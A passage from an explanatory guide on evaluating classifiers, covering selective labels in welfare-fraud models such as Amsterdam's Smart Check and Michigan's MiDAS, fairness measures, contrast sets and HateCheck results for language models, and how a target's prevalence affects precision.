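Now the office draws 300 of the 9,300 at random, investigates them, and finds 6 wrongful claims. That is 2%, which suggests 186 wrongful claims among all the unflagged applications. Estimated recall is therefore

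350 / (350 + 186) ≈ 65%.

Allowing for chance, the share of wrongful claims among unflagged applications could be between about 0.7% and 4.3% (a 95% confidence interval). The system therefore missed between 69 and 400 wrongful claims, and its recall is roughly 47% to 84%. This is precise enough to refute a vendor who advertises 90% recall, but not to choose between two systems with recall of 60% and 70%. An audit of 1,200 files that also found 2% would narrow the range to about 56% to 75%. Even if the audit of 300 had found no wrongful claims, up to about 1% of the unflagged claims could still be wrongful, and recall could be as low as 79%.

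The estimate assumes that the sample is random and that investigators examine each sampled file as thoroughly as a flagged one. Files they cannot resolve have to stay in the count. If 10 of the 300 applicants have moved away or never replied, the tester should calculate recall twice, once counting all 10 claims as honest and once counting them all as wrongful.

An audit also intrudes on people who did nothing wrong, who make up 294 of the 300 in this example. Amsterdam's investigators can request bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. An audit should use the least intrusive check that can settle the question, and the office should consider waiving penalties for what it finds. The office can also audit a larger share of the files that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be concentrated, as long as the tester weights each result by the number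 of files it represents.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model with 315 pieces of information to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Experts told the journalists that the model did little better than random selection. If a city retrains a model on the investigations that the model itself selected, it will keep investigating the kinds of people it has already investigated. An independent committee on the Rotterdam case advised cities to combine algorithmic selection with expert selection and random samples to break such feedback loops (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, 2023).

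### Remedies that rest on stronger assumptions

A random audit supplies missing labels, but investigators may still be biased if they know which files the system flagged. In a blind re-investigation, they receive a mix of flagged and unflagged files with the scores removed. Ideally they come from another office, so they don't share the habits of the staff whose decisions trained the model.

Blinding matters most when investigators try harder on one kind of file than another. Suppose they noticed only two out of every three wrongful claims in the audit. If they also missed a third of those in the flagged files, the true numbers would be 525 caught and 279 missed, and recall would still be 65%. If they missed none in the flagged files, recall would be 350/629, or 56%. Blind re-investigation works only if the evidence is still available and investigators can't guess which files the system flagged.

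When an audit is impossible, the tester can report bounds, the lowest and highest values consistent with the data. The range from 3.6% to 100% requires no assumptions about the unexamined files, and it shows how little can be learned from the records alone. Further assumptions narrow the range. If outside evidence showed that between 4% and 8% of all applications were wrongful, the city would have 400 to 800 wrongful applications, and recall would be between about 44% and 88%. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant at home. The results of those visits could provide such evidence, but a tester would have to assume that applicants and rules had changed little since.

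A common statistical shortcut gives investigated files extra weight so that they represent similar files nobody investigated. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two conditions for exact estimates. Among files that look alike in the records, the decision to investigate must be unrelated to whether the claim is wrongful. Every kind of file must also have had some chance of being investigated. The first condition fails if a caseworker investigated a file because the applicant seemed evasive at the counter, but nobody recorded that reason. The second fails if staff never investigate files with tidy accounts, because no investigated file can then represent them.

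In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova warn that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-maker saw. They propose using experts' consistency to fill in some of the missing labels. If every caseworker would pass a certain kind of file, the developer can label such files "honest". This is reasonable only if the caseworkers are right when they agree, and a good forgery might fool all of them.

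Differences between lenient and strict staff can provide more evidence about uninvestigated cases. Suppose a rota assigns applications to two caseworkers at random. The lenient one refers 5% of her files for investigation, and investigators confirm wrongful claims in 2.5% of all her files. The strict one refers 10%, and investigators confirm wrongful claims in 3.5% of all her files. Because the assignment is random, both should have received about the same share of wrongful claims, so at least 3.5% of the lenient caseworker's files probably contained one. If so, she caught at most 2.5/3.5, or about 71%, of the wrongful claims she received.

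This argument requires that files be assigned at random and that investigators apply the same standard to both caseworkers' referrals. To calculate how often the strict caseworker's extra referrals were correct, the tester must also assume that she would have referred everything her lenient colleague did. Her extra referrals then make up 5% of all files and the wrongful claims found in them 1%, so one in five was correct. But the 90% or so of files that both would pass still have no labels. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), which develops the method formally, describes the assumptions needed for an exact answer as overly strong. An office that can audit 300 files should do so before trying this method.

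### Amsterdam's Smart Check before the pilot

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, more thoroughly than most cities do, but selective labels still limited what the test could measure. The city began designing the model in 2019 to replace the caseworkers' first screening of applications. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find wrongful applications in a higher share of investigations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city found no evidence of wrongdoing in more than half of its existing investigations of applications.

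The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which had the city's subjective label "investigation worthy". Lighthouse Reports points out that caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. Suspected cases were therefore far more common in the training data than in the population the model had to screen.

The city then ran a pre-pilot in which it applied the model to applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. This is a good way to measure precision without harming people, but like the Israeli check of Lavender's selections, it could not measure recall.

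The results were biased. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model, and found that they tended to show the opposite bias, wrongly flagging more Dutch nationals and women.

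### Why the fairness measures conflict

Whether the original model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four from data that the city supplied:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
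| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants more harshly on three of the measures. It treated Dutch applicants more harshly on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the false positive share so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that measure too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

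The measures conflict because the groups contain different proportions of applications labelled worth investigating. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of a group not worth investigating. That is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants, so the data labelled about 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of non-Dutch ones as worth investigating. (Both figures are much closer to the training data than to the 7% in ordinary work, so the table is a poor guide to how often the model would flag people in daily use.)

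If r is the share of a group that belongs in the category, the false positive rate follows from r, precision and recall:

false positive rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall.

Two groups with the same precision and recall but different values of r must have different false positive rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B have made wrongful claims, and a model has 50% precision and 50% recall in both. It makes 50 correct flags and 50 wrong ones in group A, and 100 of each in group B. The false positive rate is 5.6% (50/900) in group A and 12.5% (100/800) in group B. To lower group B's rate to 5.6% without losing any correct flags, the model could make only 44 wrong flags in that group. Its precision in group B would then be 69%, so a flag would be stronger evidence against someone in group B than against someone in group A.

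A model that made no errors would have equal error rates for both groups, but would still flag more of group B. The arithmetic shows that an imperfect model can't have equal precision, recall and false positive rates across groups when r differs. However, fixing a badly built model may narrow several of these gaps at once, so the arithmetic doesn't support Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

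The difference in r may itself come from selective labels. Suppose the two groups made wrongful claims equally often, but caseworkers opened non-Dutch applicants' files only on strong grounds. Wrongful claims would then be more common among the non-Dutch files they opened. Harsher judgments of non-Dutch applicants during investigations could produce the same pattern. Random audits within each group could rule out the first explanation, and blind re-investigation could test the second. The audit of 300 files in the earlier example would be far too small to compare the groups, since it included only 6 wrongful claims.

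### The pilot and the decision to stop

Amsterdam tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among cases labelled worth investigating, the developers gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the remaining cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, so details correlated with nationality became less useful to the model for predicting the label.

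Afterwards, the false positive share was almost the same for people with Western and non-Western nationalities. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, as did an existing gap between full-time parents and people without children. Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city who opposed the project, warned that balancing the model by migration background would not guarantee fair treatment of groups such as migrant women. Internal tests found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city published its claim that the model chose applications better than staff did. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, still included this claim in September 2025, though it lists the model as out of use.

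During a pilot lasting several months in 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and Lighthouse Reports found that it was hardly better than they were at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which is plausible for a model trained on data in which half the cases were positive. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but a threshold set too low would not explain why the bias changed direction.

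Chance may explain part of it. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of everyone. A gap of 22% would then mean that it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. A model that treated the sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five. The real numbers may have been higher, but a pilot of this size could easily mislead the city about bias in either direction.

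The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are difficult to reconcile because, as Lighthouse Reports explains, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two methods on the same applications. Missed cases were also hard to detect, because staff could refer an unflagged application for investigation only if something about it happened to make them suspicious. A random audit of unflagged applications would have measured the misses, and having caseworkers screen the same applications without seeing the flags would have shown which method performed better.

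In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project manager, who wanted another year of testing, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Stopping the pilot was a reasonable response to the evidence about the model, but it did not address the caseworkers' bias.

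### Whether a confirmed case is ground truth

All these estimates treat a confirmed investigation as a correct label, but in Michigan most confirmed cases of unemployment fraud were reversed on review. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state used a program called MiDAS to find discrepancies in claimants' records, decide whether they had committed fraud and collect the money. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The program followed fixed rules that the state's unemployment agency had written.

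When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 or 14 days, it recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers produced the same result even if the claimant indicated that the false information was unintentional. The court found that MiDAS had no programming to determine intent. MiDAS charged one plaintiff $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty after she failed to answer a questionnaire she says she never saw.

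Yet Michigan's definition of fraud also requires intent, as the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in another ruling. The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed, and published the results in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Who decided the case | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
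|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

(Many news reports give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).)

Overall, the state reversed about 70% of the findings. A new model that reproduced every original finding would have scored 100% against the agency's records, yet most of its accusations would have failed the review. The lower reversal rate for cases with an investigator doesn't prove that investigators prevented half the errors, because the computer may have sent them different kinds of cases. The review covered only people the agency had accused, so it provides no information about fraud that MiDAS missed.

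A reversal isn't ground truth either. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explained its reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), halfway through its review of cases with staff involvement. In 72% of reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging wages over a quarter, which can make someone appear to have worked in weeks when they earned nothing. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Many of the reversals therefore meant only that the evidence was inadequate. According to the final review, most people whose findings were reversed had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

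Even an admission may not prove fraud. Another plaintiff in *Cahoo* conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but insisted that it was a mistake. During her bankruptcy, she signed a judgment admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70. The admission may have been true, or she may have signed it to end the dispute. Appeals can correct some wrong findings, but only for people who learn of the accusation in time and contest it, so appeal results are selective labels too.

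A tester should therefore record what each investigation established, not only whether the office confirmed the case. Suppose independent reviewers re-examine the 350 wrongful claims in the example and find that 50 were clearly deliberate, 200 were honest mistakes, and the other 100 have insufficient evidence. The system's precision for fraud is then between 50/700 and 150/700, or 7% to 21%. If 1 of the 6 wrongful claims in the random audit was deliberate, the system's recall for fraud could be anywhere from about 23% to 98%, even counting only the clear cases.

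## Testing changes of context and deliberate evasion

A tester who can't establish the right label for a case may still know how the labels of two cases should be related. People may never agree on whether the pest control post is hate speech, but the answer should be the same if the author had written "exterminators" instead of "pest control". If a system flags one version and passes the other, the tester can conclude that it made an error without knowing which label is wrong.

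A minimal pair is two cases that differ in one detail, chosen because it should, or should not, change the label. A consistency test uses pairs that should get the same label. A contrast set contains several slightly changed versions of one case, usually including some that should get a different label. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020) calls a model consistent on such a set only if it labels every item correctly.

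The method also applies to data other than text. Changing a welfare applicant's surname from a Dutch one to a Turkish one should not change their fraud score, while adding a bank statement that shows an undeclared salary should raise it. When a fighter surrenders, the laws of war forbid attacking him, although he may still belong to the same armed group. A system that scores people on their past contacts would give him the same score before and after he surrenders, so it can't be detecting who may lawfully be attacked, though it may be detecting membership.

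### Six variants of one post

Suppose a platform's policy forbids dehumanizing comparisons and protects asylum seekers. The tester writes six variants of the pest control post and gives each system the words and a description of the picture. The last three columns show what three invented systems do.

| Version | Words and picture | Required answer | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Another delivery. Somebody call pest control." A coach outside a hostel for Syrian asylum seekers | Disputed | Flag | Flag | Pass |
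| 1. Paraphrase | "One more load. Time to ring the exterminators." Same picture | Same as original | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| 2. Different group | Original words. The hostel houses Ukrainian asylum seekers | Same as original | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| 3. Misspelling | "Another delivry. Sombody call pest controll." Same picture | Same as original | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| 4. Condemnation | "A neighbour wrote 'Another delivery. Somebody call pest control.' Shame on him." Same picture | Pass | Flag | Flag | Pass |
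| 5. Innocent picture | Original words. A rat in a torn sack of flour | Pass | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| 6. Open comparison | "Another delivery of vermin." Same picture | Flag | Flag | Flag | Pass |

The tester should pass a system on the set only if it meets all six requirements, which none of these does. If the tester counted the requirements met, L would score highest with five, although it never flags anything, and J and K would score four each. With many such sets, the tester can also report how often a system meets each requirement. J's failures on variants 2 and 4 suggest that it treats groups differently and ignores quotation marks, which is more useful for a developer to know than a total score.

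An all-or-nothing score can mislead because it falls as the set grows. A system that is right about 95% of posts, with random mistakes, would get every post right in only 70% of sets of seven. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, demonstrate this with pairs of film reviews in which a small edit reverses the reviewer's opinion. One model, DeepSeek Flash, was right about 95.5% of the reviews on one side of the pairs and 92.0% on the other. If its errors were unrelated, it would be right about both reviews in 87.9% of pairs, and the actual figure was 87.7%. The score for whole pairs therefore added almost no information beyond ordinary accuracy.

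Checking whether a model got both the original and the altered statement wrong was more informative. Another model, Hy4 Preview, often missed both a hateful statement about women and its misspelled version (the correlation between the errors was 0.55). A consistency test would give the model credit for both answers because they match.

Testers who compare variants of the same post should publish the system's scores as well as its flags. At a threshold of 0.5, a paraphrase that moves a score from 0.48 to 0.52 changes the label, while one that moves it from 0.52 to 0.95 doesn't, even though the shift is much larger. Raters should confirm that each variant changes only what it is supposed to change, since some readers may find "exterminators" harsher than "pest control". The sample size is the number of sets of variants, not the number of posts. If half of 100 sets pass, the margin of error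 is about 10 percentage points either way, however many variants each set contains.

### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of this kind for hate speech. It consists of 29 functional tests, each of which checks one specific ability with a batch of short cases that all have the same label. The researchers drew up 59 candidate abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate, then kept those they could test with a single English text and a clear label. Eighteen of the tests cover kinds of hate, such as threats and slurs, and the other 11 cover harmless text that resembles hate. The researchers wrote each harmless case by making a minimal change to a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" instead of "I hate immigrants".

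Most cases came from templates with a blank for the group, which the researchers filled with each of seven groups in turn. Ten trained raters then checked the labels, with five raters per case, and agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.93). For 22 cases, fewer than four raters confirmed the intended label. The researchers dropped these and all other cases from the same templates, which left 3,728 of the original 3,901.

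They tested four systems around the end of 2020. The table gives the share of cases that two of them got right: Google's Perspective, and BERT, an early language model further trained on labelled tweets.

| Test | Right answer | Perspective | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly stated hatred of a group | Flag | 98.6% | 88.6% |
| Positive statements about a group | Pass | 54.0% | 21.7% |
| Hateful statements negated ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Pass | 3.8% | 12.8% |
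| Quoting hate to condemn it | Pass | 15.6% | 26.6% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | Pass | 28.4% | 39.5% |

Both systems seem to have learned that certain words are hateful, but little about how people use them. The BERT model also correctly classified only 35% of the template cases that mentioned women, compared with 69% to 74% for every other group. SiftNinja, a commercial filter, scored 96.2% on the negated statements, but only because it flagged very little. It caught 9% of the hateful cases, much like System L.

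A good result on HateCheck is less informative than a bad one. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a functional test shows only that a system lacks one particular weakness, and they recommend using the suite to supplement tests on real posts. HateCheck also has no conversations or pictures, so it could not include variant 5.

### How current language models do

Language models have become much better at classifying posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three older models on HateCheck under various definitions. On average, Llama 3 wrongly flagged 94% of these posts, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. When Wang and Song tested four newer models in September 2026, they singled out MiniMax M3.1 Flash for this error, which it made on 16% of such posts. Its explanations mentioned that the post was quoting someone, but it still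 penalised the quoted words. The two studies used different prompts, so not all of the difference is progress. HateCheck's cases have also been public for years and may have been in the newer models' training data.

All four newer models scored above 95% on HateCheck overall in balanced accuracy, which gives hateful and harmless cases equal weight. But changing only the name of the group flipped the label on 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax.

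The errors mostly concerned women. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It passed "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one individual, but flagged the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. Either reading is defensible, but it is indefensible to apply one to women and the other to trans people. A minimal pair can therefore show that a system has made an error without settling what the sentence means.

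Giving the models HateCheck's definition, which names sex as a protected characteristic, hardly helped. Hy4's gap for women fell from 8.3 points to 6.7, a change that could be chance. Its gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 points to 6.7, because the definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and the model began to pass posts on the grounds that immigrants weren't on the list. HateCheck counts those answers as errors, although a lawyer might say they follow the definition more closely than HateCheck's labels do.

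Reclaimed slurs are harder, because the detail that changes the label may not be in the text. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared the output of eight language models and moderation systems, most of them from 2024, with human labels on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the community concerned labelled each post. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and was lowest for the slur reclaimed by Black speakers. But the raters were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, and a filter that receives only the post lacks that information.

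Telling a system about reclaimed slurs can improve its score without making it better at distinguishing reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation to the policy of ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but its average violation score fell for both reclaimed uses (by 0.13) and derogatory ones (by 0.06). Much of the gain therefore came from greater leniency towards both, and a tester who looked only at the reclaimed posts would have missed the added leniency towards derogatory ones.

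### Paraphrases that reverse an answer

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) reports how often rewording changes a model's answer on a related task. Four language models read requirements from financial regulations, the EU's AI Act and similar rules, and judged whether each could be checked by a fixed procedure or needed judgment. Rhodes then put the same requirements in neutral wrappers that did not change their meaning, and counted how often a model changed its answer. Rhodes classed requirements as borderline if the four models had disagreed on them.

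| Model | Borderline requirements | Clear requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Opus | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 20% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13% | 10% |

The wrappers barely affected Sonnet, but when another model wrote the paraphrases, it contradicted itself on 25% of borderline requirements, compared with 8% of clear ones. Rhodes describes the reversed answers as confident, but the instructions forbade hedging, so the models had no way to express doubt. The study also tested older models on a task other than hate speech. The finding is still relevant to choosing test cases. A vendor who paraphrases only obvious examples will find the system stable, but the instability may be concentrated in posts like the pest control one.

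Repeating the question word for word would not have exposed the problem. Three of the models gave the same label 97% to 99% of the time when asked identical questions again months later, far more often than the crowdworkers in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues. A tester has to change the wording to expose the problem in a model that answers almost deterministically.

### When two systems disagree

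A tester can also compare different systems on the same text. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, combined 125 groups with standard hateful, neutral and positive phrases to make more than 1.3 million sentences, and ran them through seven systems. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For hateful sentences about "woke people", Mistral's service averaged 0.94 and OpenAI's 0.42. The systems agreed most on sentences containing the most severe slurs.

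Different systems score content on different scales, so two systems can give different scores and still make the same decision. Fasching and Lelkes therefore estimated the threshold at which each system flags content. OpenAI's service appeared to flag anything above 0.40 and Mistral's anything above 0.63. For the general-purpose language models, the threshold varied with the group being discussed.

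Some of the sharpest disagreements concerned positive sentences. Mistral's service scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count the high score as a false positive, but a platform that bans praise for hate groups would want a high score. Because Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the models no definition of hate speech, their results mix disagreement about the concept with disagreement about how to apply it. To separate the two, a tester could give the same written policy to every system that accepts one and see how much disagreement remains.

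Agreement between systems doesn't prove that they are correct. Wang and Song's four models were all wrong about the same 26 HateCheck cases. If their errors had been unrelated, all four would have been wrong together on only about three. Nearly all of the 26 were abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck's definition doesn't protect, such as "You are human garbage." The models apply a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck does, and a tester who treated their unanimous answers as correct would have adopted that definition without noticing.

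### Adding and removing the conversation

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which two separate groups of crowdworkers judged the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions. One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The majority label differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Adding context changed the label to toxic for nine of them and to non-toxic for the other four. A comment such as "Great argument!" reads differently after one that calls somebody stupid.

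The 5.2% is hard to interpret because two groups of three raters would disagree about some comments even if both saw the same thing. The study needed a third group that also worked without context, to show how many labels differ between groups that see the same thing.

Other experiments found larger effects in the opposite direction. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes one with 8,000 tweets, in which the share that raters called abusive fell from 18% to 10% when they could read the preceding thread. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports that raters who saw the parent comment called 1.2% of a sample of replies to news stories toxic, while the original raters, who had not seen it, called 7.2% toxic. Because context can make posts look better or worse, a tester has to measure its effect on the platform named in the claim.

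Most systems still judge comments in isolation, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026). Supplying the conversation doesn't guarantee that a system will use it well. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of giving classifiers the previous comment and found no evidence of improvement.

Yue and Vance found that context can even make a current model worse. They gave 1.25 million news comments to Claude Haiku 5.5. Among comments that most raters had called non-toxic, the model flagged 12% of those without any form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. The model called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

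People say "you" more often deep in a conversation, so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply. A researcher who trusted them would have concluded that online arguments escalate, but the raters' labels showed a slight fall in toxicity. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed about two thirds of the error. Showing Haiku the parent comment increased the error among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level.

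If raters label the posts with and without the conversation, the system should too, so that the tester can see whether its labels change in the same direction as theirs. The tester can also replace the real conversation with a harmless comment from an unrelated thread, to see whether the system is using the context or only reacting to extra text.

Context also includes information about the speaker. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added explicit and implicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity to posts and found that four language models changed some of their hate speech labels. In the published version, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) add that larger models were more robust. Such a change is an error for most posts, but it may be correct when the post contains a reclaimed slur. A test that penalises every change based on the speaker's identity would therefore favour systems that can't recognise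 reclaimed language.

### Opponents who adapt

People who write hateful posts or commit fraud, and armed groups, all have reasons to make a system fail. To test evasion in posts, evaluators disguise the same meaning in different ways and measure how far recall falls. HateCheck's 18 tests for hateful content include five kinds of altered spelling. Perspective was more than 95% accurate on 11 of the 18 tests, but between 68% and 89% accurate on those five.

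If members of a hate group adopt an ordinary word as an insult, a system can catch every coded use by flagging every post that contains the word, but it will also flag innocent posts. The tester should therefore pair each coded post with an innocent one that uses the same word, and report recall together with the false positive rate.

A tester of a fraud model can take files with known errors and alter only the details that applicants control, to see how many drop below the threshold for being flagged. Making the same alterations to honest files shows whether the model has begun to penalise ordinary tidiness. Information that the applicant can't write is more useful here, because a salary record from an employer is harder to fake than a box on a form. Rhodes makes the same point about software agents, and accepts automatic checks only if they read records the agent cannot alter, since checking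 the agent's own account shows only what the agent reported.

A test of a military system should include real targets, decoys, civilians who resemble fighters, and fighters who resemble civilians. The tester needs to count the decoys the system flags and the real targets it misses. Retraining a system to catch fighters in civilian clothes may make it flag more civilians, so the tester should measure the false positive rate again after every update.

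A fixed test set becomes outdated as people adapt to evade the system. Suppose 90 of every 100 hateful posts are plainly worded and 10 are coded, and a system catches 95% of the plain ones and 40% of the coded ones. Its recall is 89.5%. Then half of the people who wrote plainly see their posts removed and switch to coded language. The platform now has 45 plain posts and 55 coded ones, and recall falls to about 65%. The old test set still gives 89.5% because the system hasn't changed.

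New tools can have a similar effect even when nobody is trying to evade the filter. *HateBench* (2025) found that detectors had trouble with hateful text written by newer language models, which have larger vocabularies. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that HateCheck is static and point to "live" test sets, where people keep adding cases that fool current systems.

A tester can keep the old set of cases to check that updates haven't broken anything, and calculate the headline figure from a fresh sample drawn at fixed intervals. Some cases should stay secret so that neither opponents nor developers can prepare for them. The tester should state how much time and how many attempts outsiders have to defeat the system, because their failure means little if they tried only briefly. Each result needs a date, and a claim about recall should lapse if no one repeats the test.

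### Consistent and wrong

A system that follows a rule must give matching answers to cases that the rule treats alike, but matching answers don't show that the rule is right. WildGuard, a filter built for chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed slur in Chance and Chang's collection, so its answers on those posts were consistently wrong. A welfare model that treated every missing payslip as fraud would be just as consistent when a tester changed the claimant's surname. To detect such errors, a tester needs labels from a source such as raters, an appeals panel or an investigation.

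The requirements in a contrast set are also judgments, and experts dispute some of them. Yue and Vance treat a change from "you" to "they" as one that should hardly matter, and point out that raters barely react to the word. Someone who moderates personal attacks could reply that an insult is worse when it is addressed to its target. Even variant 4 can be disputed, because some people want platforms to remove hateful phrases no matter who repeats them.

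Röttger and colleagues avoided such disputes by leaving out anything their interviewees and the literature disagreed on, including jokes. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the suite to ten more languages, also dropped reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. These choices make the answer key more trustworthy but remove many of the posts that moderators find hardest. A tester can keep the disputed changes in a separate part of the test, say who thinks each one should matter, and score the system under both views.

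## Predicting performance where the target is rare

Hateful posts are much more common in most test sets than on real platforms. HateCheck, for instance, consists mostly of hateful cases, while fewer than one in a hundred tweets was hateful in the random samples described below. This matters because a system's precision depends on both how well the system works and how common its target is.

### Why precision falls

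Suppose a platform receives 20,000 posts, of which 0.7% are hateful. Its system catches 90% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 126 | 993 | 1,119 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 18,867 | 18,881 |
| Total | 140 | 19,860 | 20,000 |

Of the system's 1,119 flags, 126 are correct, a precision of about 11%. Its accuracy is about 95%, compared with 99.3% for a system that never flags anything. On a test set of the same size in which half the posts were hateful, the same system would make 9,000 correct flags and 500 wrong ones, for a precision of about 95%. A platform that bought the system expecting one flag in 20 to be wrong would find that nearly 18 in 20 were wrong.

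At a prevalence of one in 10,000, even a system with 50% precision is 99.99% accurate, as *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) points out.

A tester can work out the precision to expect on a platform without building a test set that has the same prevalence. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, give the formula:

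precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + FPR × (1 − π)),

where π is the platform's prevalence and FPR is the false positive rate. Recall concerns only the hateful posts and the false positive rate only the others, so changing the mixture affects neither.

Prevalence also affects which threshold looks best. Suppose that raising the threshold lowers recall to 50% and the false positive rate to 0.5%.

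| Prevalence | Precision, low threshold | Precision, high threshold | F1, low threshold | F1, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 67% | 92% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 0.7% | 11% | 41% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The low threshold has a better F1 score than the higher one on the balanced test set, but a much worse score when prevalence is 0.7%. The ranking of two different classifiers can also reverse as prevalence changes, and Brabec and colleagues warn that someone could pick a prevalence at which a favoured system scores best.

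The formula assumes that the hateful and harmless posts in the test resemble those on the platform. If the harmless posts in the test are about cooking but those on the platform are full of swearing, the false positive rate will probably be higher on the platform than in the test.

### HateDay

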